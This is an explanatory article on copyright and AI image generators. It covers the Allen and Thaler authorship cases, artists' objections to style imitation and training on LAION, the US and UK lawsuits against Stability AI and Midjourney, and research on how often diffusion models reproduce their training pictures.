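In August 2022 Jason Allen won first place for digital art at the Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a scene of robed figures in a vast ornate hall. He had made it with Midjourney, and many artists were angry when the news spread. The picture raised the question of whether American law recognises any author for such a work, whereas the earlier dispute over *Edmond de Belamy* had been about which people deserved the credit.

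Allen applied to register the picture on 21 September 2022 without mentioning AI. The US Copyright Office learned from press coverage that he had used it and asked how he had worked. The Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) summarises his answers. He would not reveal his prompts, but had entered them at least 624 times. Midjourney returned four pictures each time, giving him about 2,500 to choose from. He picked one, had Midjourney make variations of it, and chose one of those. He then enlarged it, fixed flaws in Photoshop and enlarged it again with Gigapixel AI.

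The Office was willing to consider registering Allen's own changes if he excluded the Midjourney image from his claim. He declined, so the Office refused the application. It turned down two requests to reconsider, and he sued.

The Office argues that prompts supply ideas, which copyright does not protect, while Midjourney supplies the expression, meaning the particular shapes and colours. It compares Allen to a client who tells a professional what to make. American courts have held that such a client is not an author unless the professional only carries out detailed instructions mechanically, as a printer does. The Office says Midjourney does much more than that, because its training data and initial random noise determine most of the picture.

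Allen compares his use of AI to a photographer's use of a camera, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*. The argument is serious because the Supreme Court accepted in 1884 that a photographer can be the author of a picture made by a machine. But a photographer who repeats a shot from the same position in the same light gets nearly the same photograph, while repeating a prompt with new noise gives a different picture. Allen's 624 rounds of prompting may hurt his case, because they suggest that Midjourney kept returning images he didn't want. The Copyright Office's argument is weaker for image-to-image tools, where the user supplies the layout.

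The Office's January 2025 report, the second part of *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that prompts alone did not give users enough control to count as authors with the technology then available. Copyright can still cover a person's own work that remains visible in the result, such as a drawing fed into the program, and a person's creative arrangement or alteration of AI material. The Office had already protected the text and arrangement of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* but not its AI-generated pictures, as Mills (2026) recounts in *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*. The Office has registered thousands of works made with AI.

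In a different case, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler named his software, the Creativity Machine, as the author of a picture. A federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him in 2025, reasoning that the Copyright Act makes sense only if authors are people. For example, copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights can pass to a widow or children. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, Mills reports. Under the appeals court's ruling, a machine cannot be an author, but the ruling doesn't settle how much a person has to contribute, which is the issue in Allen's case.

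Allen asked the Colorado court in August 2025 to decide the case without a trial, and the Office did the same in January 2026. At the end of August 2026, the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter* still listed no ruling. The court is reviewing a government agency's decision, and the Office argues that the court should therefore defer to it. Allen could therefore lose without the court saying how much prompting would be enough.

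### Names as prompts

Other artists objected to the use of their pictures in training. The Polish fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski became the best-known example, because adding his name to a prompt reliably produced dramatic, polished scenes. In September 2022 Melissa Heikkilä reported in *MIT Technology Review* that his name had appeared in about 93,000 prompts on Lexica, a site that collected Stable Diffusion pictures, compared with about 2,000 for Picasso's. Rutkowski feared that imitations would bury his own work in search results. Stable Diffusion 2, released that November, responded much less to his name, but a volunteer later made a LoRA file that restored the style.

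Artists could check whether their pictures were in LAION because it was public, unlike Midjourney's and OpenAI's training data. Andy Baio and Simon Willison put a searchable sample of 12 million LAION pictures online in August 2022. A few weeks later the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst opened Have I Been Trained?, which searched the full collection and let people ask for their work to be left out of future training. These requests do not affect models that people have already downloaded.

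Copyright protects particular works, not styles, so imitation of style is hard to challenge in court. It is also hard to measure. Dinu and colleagues had ChatGPT make 72 imitations of 36 works by their twelve artists, and used five networks to compare the imitations with the originals. On the filter averages and spreads that Huang and Belongie had used for style transfer, the imitations were very close to the originals, with a distance of 0.063. On VGG-19's activations, which also record the arrangement of a picture, the distance was 0.674. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT copies texture and colour but misses composition. The evidence for this is weak, because they had prompted ChatGPT for a "different composition and concept". The two distances are also on different scales, and the comparison has no unrelated pictures as a baseline.

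### Illegal pictures in LAION-5B

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to photographs of child sexual abuse. He compared entries that LAION's detector had flagged as unsafe with databases of known abuse images and found 3,226 suspected entries. Outside organisations confirmed about a thousand of them. LAION withdrew the dataset.

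In August 2024 LAION published Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion image-text pairs, after removing 2,236 links that matched child-protection groups' lists of known child sexual abuse material. That was about one link in 2.6 million in the original collection, and some were probably dead already. Matching finds only pictures that investigators have catalogued, so others may remain. The new version doesn't change models trained on the old one.

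### The lawsuits in the United States

In January 2023 the artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art website DeviantArt in California, and later added Runway as a defendant. They argue that the companies copied their works to train image models without permission or payment, and that the models produce substitutes for those works. They also argue that Stable Diffusion itself contains copies.

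The companies' main defence is fair use, an exception in American law that depends on the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. They argue that training extracts general patterns to make new pictures, and that a model does not store its examples. Stable Diffusion's size largely supports the claim about storage. Its weights, about 890 million of them, take up 3.6 gigabytes at four bytes each, and *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) puts its training set at 160 million pictures. That leaves about 22 bytes per picture, far too few to store them all, although a model could still store some.

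In October 2023, Judge William Orrick doubted that the artists' claims about the generated pictures could survive without allegations of substantial similarity to their works, according to CoinGeek. After the artists rewrote their complaint, he let part of the case go ahead in August 2024. He wrote that the type of infringement claim depended on how Stable Diffusion works and how others use it, according to IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024).

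On 28 September 2026, Orrick moved the next major hearing in the case to 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). At that hearing, he will consider whether the plaintiffs can represent other artists and whether he can decide any claims without a trial. Copyright claims remain against all four companies, along with claims under federal trademark law against Midjourney.

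Courts have disagreed about fair use in other AI cases. In June 2025, two judges in the same California district found that training language models on books was fair use on the facts before them. In September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld a ruling against an AI company that had copied Thomson Reuters' material (Music Business Worldwide, *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training*, 2026). The company had built a competing legal research tool, so the decision may not carry over to image generators.

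Companies with large picture collections are suing too. Getty Images accuses Stability AI of copying more than 12 million photographs. In April 2026 a judge dismissed one of the seven counts (Weld, *Judge Lets Getty's TM Claims Against Stability AI Proceed*, 2026) but let most of the case proceed (Bloomberg Law, *Getty's AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability's Bid for Dismissal*, 2026). The car photography company Evox has sued Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt over at least 100,000 pictures (Law360, *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*).

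Disney's suit against Midjourney concerns generated pictures of Disney's characters as well as training. *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026) describes Midjourney's failed attempt to get the prompts Disney had used that did not produce any of the pictures in the complaint. Those prompts could have shown how hard a user has to try to get a copy.

### Getty's case in London

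Getty also sued Stability AI in London. According to *Stability AI defeats Getty Images copyright claims*, by Stability's own solicitors, Bird & Bird, Getty had inferred that the company downloaded pictures in the UK, partly because it was registered and had some developers there. By the end of the trial, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training in the UK. It dropped its training claim before the judge could rule on it, along with its claim about generated pictures, according to Hogan Lovells' *United Kingdom*.

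The remaining argument was about importing. British law forbids dealing in an "infringing copy" made abroad if making it in the UK would have been infringement. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion's weights were such a copy (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this in the High Court on 4 November 2025 (*Getty Images -v- Stability AI*, 2025). She accepted that an intangible thing such as a model could count as an article, but held that the weights were not an infringing copy because they did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs.

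Getty won a small part of its trademark claim because some early versions of Stable Diffusion had produced pictures with its watermarks. Keeling (2025), in *Getty Image Loses Copyright Infringement Claim Against Stability AI*, discusses why the judge held Stability, rather than the user who typed the prompt, responsible for these pictures.

The ruling therefore did not decide whether training on Getty's pictures was lawful. In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), a short High Court judgment of 16 December, Smith had the order record that Getty had abandoned the training claims, so that nobody could later suggest the court had decided them. She let Getty appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", which no court had previously considered for an AI model, and refused Stability permission to appeal on the trademarks.

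### How often a model repeats a training picture

Nasr and colleagues had tested in 2023 whether Stable Diffusion could reproduce its training pictures:

1. They used CLIP embeddings to find near-duplicates in the training set, and took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated pictures.
2. They generated 500 pictures from each caption, or 175 million in all.
3. They looked for groups of at least 10 near-identical pictures among each 500. Different starting noise normally gives different pictures, so such agreement suggests that the model is repeating something it has memorised.
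4. They compared the likeliest cases with the training pictures.

The comparison used the distance

√( average of (a − b)² ),

where a and b are matching pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. A picture counted as extracted at 0.15 or less. If every value were off by 0.15, it would differ by about 38 steps on the usual 0–255 scale. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG gives only about 0.02.

The test found 94 near-copies, or 109 including those that the researchers identified by eye. They ran smaller tests on Google's Imagen, and also tried unusual pictures, which had few similar ones in the training set:

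| Model | Training pictures targeted | Extracted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 350,000 most duplicated | 94 | 0.03% |
| Stable Diffusion | 10,000 most unusual | 0 | 0% |
| Imagen | 1,000 most duplicated | 23 | 2.3% |
| Imagen | 500 most unusual | 3 | 0.6% |

Stable Diffusion reproduced a training picture for about one caption in 3,700. An ordinary user's chance of getting a copy is probably much lower, because the researchers used the exact captions of the pictures most likely to be memorised. The count of 94 memorised pictures is also incomplete, because the captions covered only about 0.2% of the training set and the strict test ignores looser copying. For example, a clearly recognisable portrait of Barack Obama did not count because it matched no single photograph.

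Duplication seems to be a major cause of memorisation. Most extracted pictures had at least 100 near-copies in the training set, although the search was designed to find such pictures. The unusual pictures extracted from Imagen show that a model can also memorise a picture that appears only once in its training set. The two models' rates for duplicated pictures are not directly comparable, because Imagen was tested on only the 1,000 most duplicated pictures, and Stable Diffusion on a list 350 times as long. The results for unusual pictures are better evidence that Imagen memorised more. Nasr and colleagues suggest that it did so because it was larger and was trained for longer on fewer pictures.

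Of the pictures extracted from Stable Diffusion, 58% were photographs of recognisable people, 17% showed products for sale, 14% were logos and posters, and about a tenth were other art and graphics. The study therefore supports photographers' complaints more than painters'. About 35% of the pictures carried an explicit copyright notice that restricted their use.

Much smaller models trained on CIFAR-10 memorised pictures too. Sixteen diffusion models, each trained on half the collection, generated about a million pictures in total and reproduced 1,280 training pictures, or 2.5% of the collection. Diffusion models leaked more than twice as much training data as GANs. Better models leaked more, which fits the theory that diffusion models make new pictures only because they don't fit their training objective perfectly.

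*Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that these attacks relied on outside help, such as known captions, a searchable training set or several models trained on different data. The attacks show that a model can reproduce its training images, but not that someone without such help could retrieve a chosen one.

Research on recovering training data has since influenced a Munich court, which held in GEMA v. Suno, a 2026 case about a music generator, that a model copies the works that can be recovered from it. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores an imperfect copy, and notes that the ruling contradicts the London one. The comparison fits the 94 pictures much better than the rest of Stable Diffusion's training set, which nobody has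 shown to be recoverable. According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, England's Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's appeal in the week of 9 November 2026 and consider whether a model can be an "infringing copy".
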